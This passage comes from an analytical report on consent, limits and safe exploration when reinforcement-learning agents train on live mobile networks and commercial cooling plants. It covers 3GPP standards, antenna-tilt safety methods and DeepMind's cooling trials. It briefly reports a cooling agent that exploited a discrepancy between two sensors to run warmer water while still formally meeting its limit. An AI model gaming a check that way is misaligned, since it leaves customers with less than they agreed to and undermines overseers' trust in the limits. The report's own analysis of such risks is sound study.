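Other parts of V19.3.0 do call for agreement between the participants in training. In *federated learning*, the participants are a server and several clients, which exchange versions of a shared model but not their data. In *distributed training*, the producer splits one training job among several training functions, to finish sooner or because the job is too large for one machine. *Transfer learning* uses what one model has learned to train another.

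| Technique | Who has to agree | What has to wait for the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The server and the clients | Sharing any information |
| Distributed training | The training functions that take part | Sharing any information |
| Transfer learning | The entities that exchange the knowledge | Exchanging and using it |
| Reinforcement learning | Nobody | Nothing |

ETSI uses the term "prior agreement" for federated and transfer learning and "mutual agreement" for distributed training. In each case, the agreement protects information passed between parties. The danger in RL comes mainly from actions, and the simplest arrangement involves only a consumer and a producer. The drafters could reasonably argue that RL needs no similar statement about agreement, because the consumer agrees by making the request. In federated learning, the server may select a client that did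 not make the request, so someone has to find out whether that client is willing to take part.

This reply fails when the agent's actions affect equipment that belongs to someone else. The consumer can list such equipment in the field rLImpactedScope. Much like a federated client, the owner of a listed cell did not request the training but contributes to it. The client contributes data and computing time, and the owner contributes part of its customers' service. If the client's contribution requires a prior agreement, it is difficult to see why the owner's should not. 3GPP gives no reason for the difference, and the drafters may have had a single operator in mind.

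Copying the sentence into the RL clause would achieve little by itself. It appears in a note on federated learning and in the description of distributed training, but no agreement is mentioned in the six formal requirements for federated learning or the single one for distributed training. These passages also do not specify what the agreement should contain, how long it lasts or how a participant can end it. Since the participants are training functions, the "agreement" could be a software setting that nobody has reviewed.

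The field isAvailableForFLTraining may be a better example to follow. It shows whether a training function is available to start or join federated learning for a particular model, and it defaults to FALSE, so a function that nobody has configured is left out. The RL fields include no equivalent. If each cell had such a field for live exploration, the producer could check it before training and exclude every cell whose owner had not switched it on. An unset field would then count as a refusal, although a field set to TRUE would not prove consent, because an engineer might have switched it on for purely technical reasons.

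### What subscriber consent could contribute

3GPP's standards cover subscribers' consent, but only to the use of their personal data. The rules are in clause 6.2.9 of TS 23.288, the specification for network data analytics. The network stores each subscriber's choice and the purpose it covers, such as analytics or model training. Before a network function collects the subscriber's data for that purpose, it checks the stored choice. Under Annex V of TS 33.501, 3GPP's security specification, the subscriber can revoke consent, and the network must then stop the processing that depended on it.

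None of this covers actions that change a subscriber's service. Suppose Ana refuses to let the network use her data for model training. The network leaves out her measurements, but the power controller still lowers the power in her cell, and her calls drop along with everyone else's. Her refusal may even leave her worse off. An RL training set can include measurements from individual phones, and if the reward depends on those, leaving out Ana's means the agent isn't penalized for her dropped calls.

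Much of the procedure would still suit exploration. A stored record would show who agreed and to what, which a training request does poorly because an authorised consumer can modify or delete it. Consent would be limited to a stated purpose, so permission to explore power settings to reduce dropped calls would not cover experiments to save electricity. If the producer had to check the record before every training run, that would include runs it started itself and runs that a software function requested. Revoking consent would send the producer an instruction to stop, so the operator would not have to find and suspend each running process.

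What would have to change is the unit of consent. The network can leave out one subscriber's data, but it cannot give one subscriber a separate transmit power. Suppose the controller therefore explores in a cell only when none of the connected phones belongs to someone who has refused, and 2% of subscribers refuse. If refusals are independent, the chance that a cell is free for exploration is 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of connected phones:

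| Connected phones | Chance that nobody has refused |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 200 | 2% |

Individual refusal is thus workable in a quiet cell at night but would almost end exploration in a busy one. For busy cells, storing one consent per cell from each operator that uses it would be more realistic. That would solve the problem of shared cells, but the consent would come from the operators, not from Ana.

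### Proposals for Release 20

3GPP could add a consent step in Release 20. The place to propose one is its *Study on Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML) management Phase 3* (2025), TR 28.882, which contained little more than headings in October 2025. The finished study will not be binding, because 3GPP's technical reports do not contain mandatory requirements. To take effect, a proposal has to move from the study into a specification such as TS 28.105.

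Ericsson's *Use case on enhancing Reinforcement Learning with performance targets* (2025), the main RL proposal for the study, would let consumers state targets for the training as well as limits. A target is something to improve, such as the rate of dropped calls, while a limit keeps something else from getting worse in the process. Ericsson argued that an agent with limits alone may learn only to avoid breaching them. In its February 2026 follow-up, Ericsson explained that a consumer should not simply write its target as a limit, because the best achievable value is often unknown before exploration. If the limit is too strict, there may be no policy that satisfies it, and if it is too lenient, a trivial policy will satisfy it.

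Targets would make consent more specific, just as a stated purpose does for consent to data use. An operator that accepts slower downloads in return for fewer dropped calls has not agreed to accept them in return for a lower electricity bill. If the request included targets, the operator could see which trade it was being asked to accept.

Ericsson's treatment of the limits is less reassuring. The November draft described them as "hard expectations" that the producer must enforce, but also as the consumer's "preference", which the producer may consider. The February draft dropped "hard expectations" and kept "preference", although it added that the limits define the space in which the agent operates. If a limit defines what the consumer has agreed to, the producer cannot weigh it against other considerations, because the trial no longer has the consumer's consent once the agent exceeds it.

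3GPP's *Plenary and OAM Chair notes and conclusions* (2026) record how other companies reacted in February to the four technical versions Ericsson had offered. NEC and Samsung preferred the simplest, in which the consumer names a performance measure and says whether it should go up or down. NEC warned that two versions with target values could turn targets into limits. The remaining version would let the consumer set different target values for different contexts. NEC found it too complex, and Samsung also objected to it.

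Contexts would also be useful for limits, since an operator may accept a loss at night that it would refuse by day or during an emergency. NTT DOCOMO asked about emergencies, and Nokia asked what happens when targets conflict. Ericsson's revised draft leaves conflicting targets to the producer's judgement.

The meeting sent the paper back for revision, and the notes record no approval. It was the only RL paper on the AI study's agenda, and none of the comments concerned consent. A search of the group's papers from 2025 and early 2026 found no proposal for explicit, implied or predefined consumer consent to online RL. The search did not cover every paper and found no papers dated after February 2026.

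### A standing policy for night-time trials

An operator does not have to wait for 3GPP. It can write down its own predefined consent, as a standing policy that applies to every live training run, whoever starts it. For example:

> The producer may explore the transmit power of cells 1 to 12 between 01:00 and 05:00, from 1 March to 29 May. It may move each cell's power by up to 1 decibel from the usual setting, and may explore in at most 5% of decisions. No cell's average download speed may fall more than 5% below its February average for the same hour. The operator may stop the trials at any time, and the producer will then restore the usual settings.

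If the agent makes one decision per cell every 15 minutes, it makes 192 decisions a night, of which about ten are exploratory. If 2% of the exploratory decisions degrade the service, as in the earlier example of the power controller, the operator should expect about one degradation every five nights, or 17 over the 90 nights. Whoever signs the policy should see this figure before signing.

The February baseline also keeps the standard from slipping over time. If the policy instead compared each night with the previous four weeks, a 5% loss in the first four weeks would become part of the new baseline, and after three such periods the speed could be 14% lower without a breach.

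Much of the policy fits into V19.3.0, but the operator has to settle several points with the producer:

| Term | Where it can go | What the operator still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 to 12 | rLEnvironmentScope | Which neighbouring cells the trials may affect |
| 01:00 to 05:00 | rLEnvironmentScope | That these are the hours of training, and that they apply together with the list of cells |
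| Up to 1 decibel | The general control on a model's outputs | That the control also covers exploratory actions |
| 5% of decisions | No field in RLRequirement | The whole term |
| 5% loss of speed | rLPerformanceRequirements | The baseline, and what happens after a breach |
| Expiry on 29 May | terminationConditions, a text field | That the producer will act on the date |
| Right to stop | Suspending the training and deactivating the model | That the usual settings return |

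ETSI defines the scope as a choice between a list of equipment, an area and a time window, which suggests that each entry holds only one of them. To limit exploration to certain cells at certain hours, the operator would then need one entry for the cells and another for the hours. A producer that required only one of the two entries to match could explore in cell 7 at noon, or in any cell at 2 a.m.

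RLRequirement has no field for the limit of 1 decibel, but V19.3.0 has a general capability that lets a consumer configure the allowed range of a model's outputs. An RL agent's outputs are its actions, so a range of 1 decibel should restrict exploration too, provided that the exploratory actions pass through the same control.

Under the policy, the producer can retrain the model in April without asking again, as long as it keeps to the 12 cells and the permitted hours. If the energy-saving function requests a trial in cell 13, the producer refuses, even though the function is authorised to make requests. Any other operator that shares one of the 12 cells must also sign the policy and needs its own right to stop.

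Suppose that at 02:15 the speed in cell 7 falls 8% below the baseline. The producer restores the usual power in that cell and reports the breach. At 02:40 the operator decides to stop the trials everywhere. Suspending the training leaves the model in control, so the operator also deactivates the model. Whether the model stays in control also matters on the night of 29 May, when the permission to explore ends. The policy above does not say whether the operator can keep using the trained model after that, so the operator should add a sentence on this before signing.

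The policy records only the operator's consent. Trials at night affect fewer people, but disproportionately night workers and those who need an ambulance at 3 a.m. The operator could exclude the cell that serves a hospital from trials, announce the dates and let subscribers object. If the agent stopped exploring whenever an objector's phone was in the cell, it could still explore in about four-fifths of the night's intervals, assuming ten phones in the cell and 2% of subscribers objecting.

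## Antenna tilt: methods for keeping exploration within an agreed loss

The standing policy for the power controller allows each cell a 5% loss of speed, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing which trials to make on a given night. Different rules expose subscribers to very different risks under the same 5% limit. Researchers have tested several such rules on antenna tilt, which an operator can change remotely and which can leave people without a signal if the agent sets it badly.

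### What the tilt changes

An antenna on a mast usually points slightly below the horizontal, at an angle called its *downtilt*. According to *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2020), a larger downtilt gives a stronger signal over a smaller area, which lets the cell serve more users at once but may leave holes in the coverage.

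An antenna that points too far out also causes interference in the surrounding sectors, which *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (2022) calls overshooting. Tilting the antenna down reduces the interference and strengthens the signal nearby. But Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* that too much downtilt leaves some phones without the minimum signal they need. In all three studies, the agent can tilt an antenna up, tilt it down or leave it alone.

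A limit on the size of each step is easy to agree on but hard to interpret. Vannella and Aumayr both simulate antennas 32 metres high with downtilts between 1° and 16°. On flat ground, the centre of the beam reaches the ground at a distance of

height / tan(downtilt)

| Step | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1° to 2° | 1,833 m | 916 m |
| 5° to 6° | 366 m | 304 m |
| 15° to 16° | 119 m | 112 m |

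The beam also serves phones beyond its centre, so these distances are not the limits of coverage. Still, an operator that agrees to "one degree at a time" is allowing a far larger change in a cell with a shallow tilt than in a cell with a steep one.

### A limit on the average

The textbook way to build a limit into RL is to measure the harm separately from the reward. Write c_t for the cost at step t, such as the minutes that users in the cell spend without coverage, and d for the largest total cost that the operator accepts. The agent then has to

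maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. This is *constrained RL*. Its advantage over a penalty in the reward is that faster downloads cannot make up for a cost above d.

A limit on expected loss can allow rare but severe outages because it constrains only the average. If an operator accepts an expected loss of one minute of coverage per night, a tilt policy that loses exactly one minute every night meets the limit, but so does one that loses nothing on 99 nights and 100 minutes on the hundredth. The second policy could leave someone unable to call an ambulance for more than an hour and a half.

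A limit on the worst cases would distinguish between the two policies. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss over the worst x% of outcomes, for a chosen x. Over the worst 5% of nights, the first policy still loses one minute per night, while the second loses 20, because its 100 minutes are averaged over five nights. Vannella and colleagues use this measure to evaluate their results, but not as a constraint during training.

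The operator could instead limit the probability of a breach, but this may not help, because such a limit does not account for the size of the breach. The second policy would satisfy a rule that the cell may lose more than five minutes on at most 1% of nights. Such rules are also hard to satisfy during learning. *inRAN* (2026), which presents a method for controlling mobile networks under a probability constraint, warns that the usual ways of choosing the next trial cannot reliably satisfy such a constraint, particularly when network conditions change.

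Constrained RL may also keep to the limit only after learning ends, which is a problem on a live system. A common method, PPO-Lagrangian, subtracts a penalty for each unit of cost from the reward and raises the penalty while the average cost exceeds the limit, d. The agent therefore has to breach the limit, often many times, before the penalty is high enough to change its behaviour.

In *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) counted these breaches in a simulation. The agent divided processor time and memory among servers whose response time had to stay below 50 milliseconds. PPO-Lagrangian and another constrained method, CPO, each made more than 60,000 changes that broke the limit before settling on a policy, while the paper's method made about six. When the load on the servers increased over time, the paper's method made about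 20 such changes, CPO about 23,000 and PPO-Lagrangian about 64,000.

The comparison favours Hammar's method because it only has to identify safe settings, while the other two search for the best policy. Engineers also normally train the other two in simulators. Still, the count shows that a safe final policy is weak evidence that its training was safe. An operator that agrees to "constrained RL" on a live network should ask whether the constraint applies from the first action.

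### Copying the existing controller where data are scarce

Vannella and colleagues avoid exploration during training altogether. Their agent learns offline from the records of the controller that already runs the network, the *baseline*, and is meant to depart from it only where the records contain enough evidence. The method is *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*, and it has four steps:

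1. The baseline runs as usual, and the operator records each state, tilt change, reward and following state.
2. The software counts how often each action occurs in each state, or in similar ones.
3. If an action's count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline did.
4. The rest of the probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

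Suppose that the operator has 100 records of a certain state, the threshold is 10, and tilting down has the highest estimated value of the well-recorded actions:

| Action | Baseline | Records | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt up | 5% | 5 | 5% |
| Leave alone | 60% | 60 | 0% |
| Tilt down | 35% | 35 | 95% |

If tilting up had happened to go well all five times, an ordinary agent might have concluded that it was the best action and used it everywhere. This method would still tilt up only 5% of the time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes this version, which has a safety proof, and a variant that stops taking a rare action if its estimate is poor, which does well in experiments.

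A higher threshold makes the method more cautious. If the threshold is very high, the new policy copies the baseline everywhere and improves nothing. If it is zero, the method becomes ordinary RL.

Vannella and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city network with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. Their two baselines were a set of engineers' rules that already ran in a real network and an RL agent whose training they had stopped early. The new policies learned from 100 records. The scores below combine coverage, capacity and interference, and a score closer to zero is better.

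| Policy | Average | Worst 5% of runs | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | −0.562 | −0.649 | −0.681 |
| Part-trained agent | −0.327 | −0.448 | −0.527 |
| New policy from its records | −0.278 | −0.399 | −0.486 |
| Engineers' rules | −0.219 | −0.309 | −0.626 |
| New policy from their records | −0.151 | −0.224 | see below |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 | −0.295 |

Both new policies beat their baselines. The policy that learned from the engineers' rules closed 87% of the gap between those rules and the best policy. Its worst-cell score appears in the paper as 0.295, which is probably a misprint for −0.295, since every other score is negative.

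The engineers' rules perform well on average, but their worst cell does almost as badly as it does under random changes. In this line of research, "safe" means at least as good as the existing controller, so a policy can count as safe while leaving some subscribers with the poor service they already have. That may be a reasonable standard for a trial, because those subscribers are no worse off than before. But an operator that promises a "safe" trial should not let subscribers think this guarantees a minimum level of service.

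The results are better evidence for learning from old records than for the safety rule. In one set of tests, the new policies beat their baselines with as few as 50 records and a threshold of 100. No action can occur 100 times in 50 records, so an agent that followed the rule would have copied the baseline everywhere and could not have beaten it. Vannella and colleagues probably apply the rule only while estimating the value of each action, then let the finished agent choose by those estimates, however few records support them. An operator that wants the rule's protection would also have to enforce it when the agent acts.

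The method also depends on varied records. Engineers' rules nearly always do the same thing in the same situation, which leaves little evidence about the alternatives. Vannella and colleagues suspect that this is why the results from the engineers' rules were so sensitive to the threshold, especially for the worst cell. An operator can get more varied records by letting the old controller make some random changes, but this is exploration on live users and needs the same agreement as any other exploration.

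*Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) has this limit too, though it concerns a different setting, the coding scheme that determines how much data each transmission carries. Its agent learned from measurements on a 5G testbed and came to prefer different schemes from those the existing scheduler chose. The measurements reflect only the scheduler's choices, so they cannot show whether the agent's are better. The paper leaves a test with the agent in control for later.

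In 2020, Vannella and colleagues wrote that the risk of degraded service had kept RL for antenna tilt out of real networks. Their own study also relied on a simulator for both the records and the tests.

### A budget for losses

Some operators will accept a certain loss in return for faster learning. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, show how an agent can ration it. A *bandit* problem is a simple form of RL in which the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options, and its choice does not affect the rewards available later. One option is the default, for example a cell's present tilt. At every point in the trial, the agent must satisfy

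total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the default would have earned so far

where α is the share of the reward that the operator is prepared to lose. Wu's example is a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% short of its usual revenue at any time, so α is 0.1.

Suppose the present tilt earns 100 units an hour, the trial lasts 20 hours and α is 0.05. The present tilt would earn 2,000 units in total, so the agent must earn at least 1,900 and may lose at most 100. A new tilt might earn up to 60 units an hour less than the present one. The agent can therefore spend one hour on a new tilt but not two, because two might lose 120 units.

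The agent also has to wait, because the condition applies after every hour and not only at the end. The table shows the worst case if the agent keeps the present tilt until the hour of the trial:

| Hour of the trial | Minimum total | Worst-case total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 40 | No |
| 6 | 570 | 540 | No |
| 11 | 1,045 | 1,040 | No |
| 12 | 1,140 | 1,140 | Yes |
| 20 | 1,900 | 1,940 | Yes |

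Each hour at the present tilt adds 5 units to the budget, so the agent can make the trial from hour 12. If the operator checked only the total at the end, the agent could make the trial in the first hour. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) compares limits that hold at every step with limits that hold only at set checkpoints. It also shows that the early hours need protection because a standard bandit algorithm explores heavily at the start, before it has built up a budget.

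Wu's algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates a range for each tilt that probably contains the tilt's true average reward. It picks the tilt with the highest upper end, since that one could turn out to be best. It then checks whether the total reward would still satisfy the condition if this tilt and every new tilt already tried earned only the lower end of their ranges. If so, the agent tries the tilt. Otherwise, it keeps the default.

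The algorithm re-estimates the results of past trials as it learns. Suppose the trial in hour 12 goes well and the lower end of the new tilt's range rises from 40 to 80. For a second trial in hour 13, the pessimistic total is 1,100 + 80 + 80 = 1,260, above the minimum of 1,235, so the agent may go ahead. If the lower end had stayed at 40, the total would have been 1,180 and the agent would have had to keep the present tilt.

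Caution slows learning. With α at 0.025, a 60-unit trial would have to wait until hour 24, after the 20-hour trial has ended. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) explains that, more generally, an agent has less room to explore when it may only take actions it knows to be safe. Wu and colleagues prove that some extra loss is unavoidable, but that their algorithm keeps it smaller than the obvious alternative does, which is to save up a large budget first and then learn without restraint. Their experiments used only synthetic problems.

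For an operator, the main danger is that this limit sounds stricter than it is. The standing policy for the power controller also had a limit of 5%, but it applied to each hour separately, so losing 60% of the usual speed in one hour would have breached it. Under Wu's condition, the same hour is acceptable if the agent has built up enough budget beforehand. The budget has no upper limit, and after 30 days at the default tilt it reaches 3,600 units, enough for 36 hours without any service. An operator could prevent this by resetting the budget every night and adding a minimum for each hour.

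Gains also add to the budget. An hour at a tilt that yields 110 units adds 15, three times as much as an hour at the default. If the gain comes from people near the mast, it can allow later experiments whose losses fall on people at the edge of the cell. Separate budgets for the two groups would prevent this if the operator can measure the groups separately.

Later work addresses some of the other gaps. Wu's main algorithm applies its limit to the *expected* reward, so an unlucky run can still fall below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the reward the agent actually collects, for fields such as health care where no larger loss is tolerable. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the baseline's reward vary from round to round, which suits a network that is busier in the evening. But all these methods need a good estimate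 of what the default would have earned, and that estimate can be wrong if a neighbouring cell changes its tilt during the trial.

### Checking each action before it happens

An *action filter* checks each action before it reaches the network, rather than limiting the total loss as a budget does. Aumayr and colleagues built one for tilt, which they call a safety shield, and tested two versions on a simulated network of 21 cells. The agent and one or more baselines each propose a change, and the shield selects which to carry out.

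The *state predictor* is a model that estimates how each proposed change would affect the cell, and the shield carries out the change with the best predicted effect. The agent began far below the baseline without the shield, especially in coverage, but performed much like the baseline from the start when the shield was used, and slightly better early on.

This protection depends on the accuracy of the forecasts. Aumayr and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is less accurate on data unlike its training data, and exploration tends to produce such data. In the main experiment, they trained and tested the predictor in the same simulator. They also tried a predictor trained on a real network's history and found it about as good, but they still tested it in the simulator. The predictor also evaluates only one change to one cell at a time. Tilting down either of two neighbouring cells might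 be harmless, but tilting both down could leave a coverage gap between them.

The *k-shield* puts the baseline in control with probability k, which starts close to 1, and the agent in control the rest of the time. It lowers k by a fixed amount, 0.1 in the main experiment, whenever the average reward over recent episodes is at least as high as over the episodes before, and it makes no forecasts. In simulation, control moved gradually to the agent as it improved. Because k never rises, the shield does not bring the baseline back if a new building changes the radio conditions after k has reached zero. An operator that relied on the shield would need a separate fallback.

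Both versions need a baseline that is safe in the conditions the agent meets, which Aumayr and colleagues call the main limitation. Hammar and colleagues try to avoid needing one. Their method first observes the network and uses a map of its causes and effects, with 220 variables and 367 links, to estimate a region of safe settings. It then tries new settings inside that region, favouring those expected to give the most information for their cost, and enlarges the region as results come in.

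The team ran the method on a laboratory 5G network of four base stations, with radio links simulated in software and artificial customer traffic. In one test, it had to find processor allocations that kept data rates above 5 megabits per second and power use below 95 watts. It learned up to ten times faster than methods that ignored the network's causal structure, but it started with 168 hours of measurements that the team had already collected.

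On the testbed, a setting counted as "safe" if the method estimated with 70% confidence that it had at least an 80% chance of meeting the requirements. Even if that estimate is correct, the setting may break the requirements one time in five. Both thresholds are adjustable, and an operator that agrees to this kind of filter should choose them itself.

### Practice in a simulator, then release in stages

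The most common precaution is to let the agent make its early mistakes in a simulator. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier RL methods for tilt need large amounts of simulated data and lack safety guarantees. It proposes a method that needs fewer trials and shares what it learns between similar areas of the network.

Mendo, Outes-Carnero and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization*, show what such practice can achieve. At Ericsson, they trained agents on 500 simulated campaigns, each with 20 steps of at most one degree. They then tested them on a larger network of 273 cells, where the agents could adjust 183. This network was also simulated, but with a different layout. The measure was the share of traffic with good coverage and good quality:

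| Controller | Average improvement after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Engineers' rules | 16.3% |
| Agents without information about neighbouring cells | 27.6% |
| Agents with that information | 31.6% |
| The same agents, still learning during the test | 32.4% |

The agents outperformed the engineers' rules from the first step, so the practice had removed the erratic start in this simulation. Learning during the test added a little to the improvement, which peaked at 34.0% after 14 steps and then declined. Mendo and colleagues conclude that the learning eventually starts to deteriorate. The agents did not explore during the test, so a cap on the exploration rate would not have prevented the decline. A limit based on the network's performance before the trial would not have detected it either, because the network was still performing far better than it had then. An operator could also compare the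 agent's results with its own best result and stop the learning when they fall below it.

Practice in a simulator is limited because the simulator differs from the real network. Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks* (2022) describes this "reality gap" as the main obstacle so far. Ericsson found that it helped to add random variations to the simulator, so that the agent learns to cope with a range of conditions, and to adjust the simulated data to look more like real data. Neither method can prepare the agent for a condition that nobody thought to include, such as a crane that blocks a signal for a month.

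A staged rollout is meant to catch such problems while few people are exposed. The operator installs the policy in a handful of cells, checks the results and then extends it. This works well for frequent problems but often misses rare ones. Suppose a policy causes a serious loss of coverage once in every 200 days that a cell runs it. A week's trial in 5 cells covers 35 cell-days, so the chance of seeing no failure is 0.995³⁵, or about 84%. Once the operator extends the policy to 100 cells, it should expect a failure about every two days.

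A small trial may also miss problems that arise only when neighbouring cells change together. If five scattered cells use the new policy, the tilts of the cells around them do not change. To test how neighbouring cells affect each other when they all use the policy, the operator has to include a whole cluster, which exposes more people in one place to the trial.

Rollout also has to be repeated, because each round of training produces a new version. In *RLOps*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2021) set out a full life cycle for RL in Open RAN, from specification and simulation to monitoring on the live network. Open RAN lets operators combine network equipment and software from different suppliers. But its specifications leave model management to vendors, according to Bensalem, Gentzen and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge*. They report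 that operators still update models by hand or by rules of thumb, which will not work for hundreds of applications, and that networks risk either outdated models or disruptive rollouts.

Bensalem proposes another RL agent that decides when to install each new version. In simulation, it tended to favor stability over accuracy for the applications with the tightest deadlines. But this agent also explores while it learns, so training it on a live network would be a second experiment, in which it might install a version at a bad moment. An operator's consent to tilt trials does not cover this second experiment.

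### How much of the evidence comes from live networks

Most of the evidence comes from simulators and stored data. Kabeer, Nordin and Lau (2026), in *From Data to Deployment*, reviewed 72 journal articles from 2022 to 2026 on data-driven optimisation of mobile networks, not all of them about RL. They classified each by the most realistic setting in which its authors tested the method:

| Setting | Articles |
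|---|---|
| Analysis of stored data | 45 |
| Replay or emulation | 7 |
| Simulation | 11 |
| Physical experiment | 9 |
| Sustained control of a live network | 0 |

To qualify for the last category, a method has to act by itself on a production network over repeated cycles, and the researchers have to monitor the effect on service and document how they would recover from a failure. An operator would want roughly these conditions in an agreement, and none of the 72 articles met them. Only four clearly reported how the network performed after the method had acted. The search terms favoured real-world measurements, so the review probably did not miss many field experiments published in journals, but it excluded conference papers and company reports, where many commercial trials would appear.

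Real data can make a study look closer to live use than it is. *Cells on Autopilot* (Illian, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to adjust the settings that determine which cell a phone connects to. In a study with real-world data, it reports results up to 167% better than conventional adjustments. That is a reason to consider a live trial, but it doesn't show how many connections the agent would drop while learning on a live network.

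Companies have gone further than the journals by using agents in working networks. Besides the Swisscom project, Ericsson reported in 2022 that agents trained in simulators had raised download speeds by 12% in one operator's network. The account omits the number of cells, the duration and how often service fell below an agreed level, so readers cannot tell whether some cells got worse while the network improved overall.

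The tilt trial in Malaga is more informative about duration, with eight rounds of changes over five weeks, but a trial of that size provides little evidence about rare failures. If all eight rounds had passed without a breach, and the rounds were independent, the true chance of a breach could still be as high as 31% per round at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 rounds without a breach, or more than three and a half years at Malaga's pace.

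## Cooling plants: learning on equipment that belongs to a customer

Unlike a mobile operator that lets an agent adjust its own antennas, a supplier that trains an agent on a customer's equipment is risking property it doesn't own, and the customer may know little about how the agent learns. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two such trials. DeepMind and Google developed the agent, and Trane Technologies provided the building management system, the software that normally runs the cooling. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

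In such a plant, chillers cool water, pumps send it to the building to absorb heat from the air, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Engineers write rules that determine which machines run and at what settings. Every five minutes, the agent could override these rules through 12 settings. In one plant, it could set each chiller's water temperature anywhere from 40 to 52°F (4 to 11°C) and choose how much water the pumps moved. The team left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules because switching a chiller on or off committed the plant to that choice for at least two hours.

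The agent's reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. With that reward alone, the best policy would be to switch the plant off, so the limits on the agent had to cover everything else the customers cared about.

### Turning a manager's judgement into limits

The developers worked out 83 limits with Trane and the facility managers. Of these, 59 restricted the agent's actions, such as the coldest water it could request, and the agent could always obey them. The other 24 restricted sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. These depend on the weather and the building as well as the agent, so the agent had to forecast them:

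1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks forecast the energy use and the 24 readings over the next 15 minutes for each combination.
3. The agent discarded any combination whose forecast came too close to a limit, with a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
4. In 95% of decisions it took the combination with the lowest forecast energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5% it explored, favouring combinations that looked promising but uncertain.

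The agent made 288 decisions on each day it was in control, and about 14 of them were exploratory. It had control on alternate days for three months, so it made roughly 650 exploratory decisions at each site. All of them had passed the forecast in step 3, so they were safer than random trials if the forecasts were right.

The limits themselves were harder to get right. Facility managers can easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but these managers had never had to list them all in advance. Some of the limits they chose conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Others ruled out things the old controller did regularly. The limit on one temperature depended on six other values, some of which the managers could change. Luo and colleagues also knew that the customers would tolerate small breaches of the sensor limits, but found it very hard to get anyone to quantify how bad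 a breach would be.

This list is much more specific than anything in the mobile-network standard's RLRequirement. The developers also had the agent plan over a fixed period instead of discounting later rewards, partly because facility managers find that easier to follow. But a list of limits prevents only the problems its writers thought of. For example, the agent did not wear out the chillers by switching them on and off too often, because someone had thought to prohibit that.

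A sensor reading can also stay within a limit when the actual temperature does not. At times the chilled water had to stay at or below 45°F as measured by a sensor in the main pipe, and a sensor inside one chiller read 2°F higher than that one. The agent learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a correction for a miscalibrated sensor, and it may have been. But if the main-pipe sensor was the inaccurate one, the customer was getting warmer water than it had agreed to. An owner should ask when the sensors used to check the limits were last calibrated.

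During the trials, the developers also worked with Trane to relax the limits when the agent was too constrained. Luo and colleagues do not report whether the facility managers approved each change. A relaxed limit permits actions that the customer had previously ruled out, so it should need the same approval as the original, whereas a tighter limit can take effect immediately.

### What the trials saved

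To compare the agent with the old controller, Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each daily handover and grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand. They compared hours only within each group. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building.

Neither figure has an error range, and some of the savings may not come from learning. The savings grew during the trial, but the team was also fixing software and the weather turned cooler, which helped the agent. It saved less when the weather was hot and the plant was near full capacity, so savings over a full year in a hot climate might be smaller. However, engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials, and the agent might save more at a plant where they hadn't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reasonably treats the work as two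 field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

Luo and colleagues also report that the occupants were as comfortable as before. They base this on the agent keeping to the managers' limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. That is good evidence that the plant behaved normally, but it shows that people were comfortable only if the limits were the right ones, and they report no survey of the occupants.

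### Who could refuse, override and stop

Unless someone switched the agent on, the old controller ran the plant. Luo and colleagues describe who could change that:

| Decision | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Set the limits | The facility managers, with Trane and the developers |
| Put the agent in control | The operator of the building management system |
| Stop the agent by hand | The developers or Trane |
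| Stop the agent automatically | Software, if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or proposed no action |
| Restart after a manual stop | Trane |

The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before it reached the equipment.

The facility managers appear only in the first row. They could rule out a setting in advance and could presumably ask Trane to stop the agent, but Luo and colleagues do not mention a switch that the managers could use themselves. They also do not say how the owners agreed to the trials, or whether anyone explained the 5% exploration rate or told the residents, the students or the clinic about the trials. The managers cooperated by helping to write the limits, but this does not establish what the owners consented to.

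The override was well designed. When someone stopped the agent, the old controller took over completely, whereas in the mobile-network standard a learned policy can stay in control after its training ends. After a manual stop, the agent also could not resume until Trane flipped the switch again, so the plant stayed under the old controller by default.

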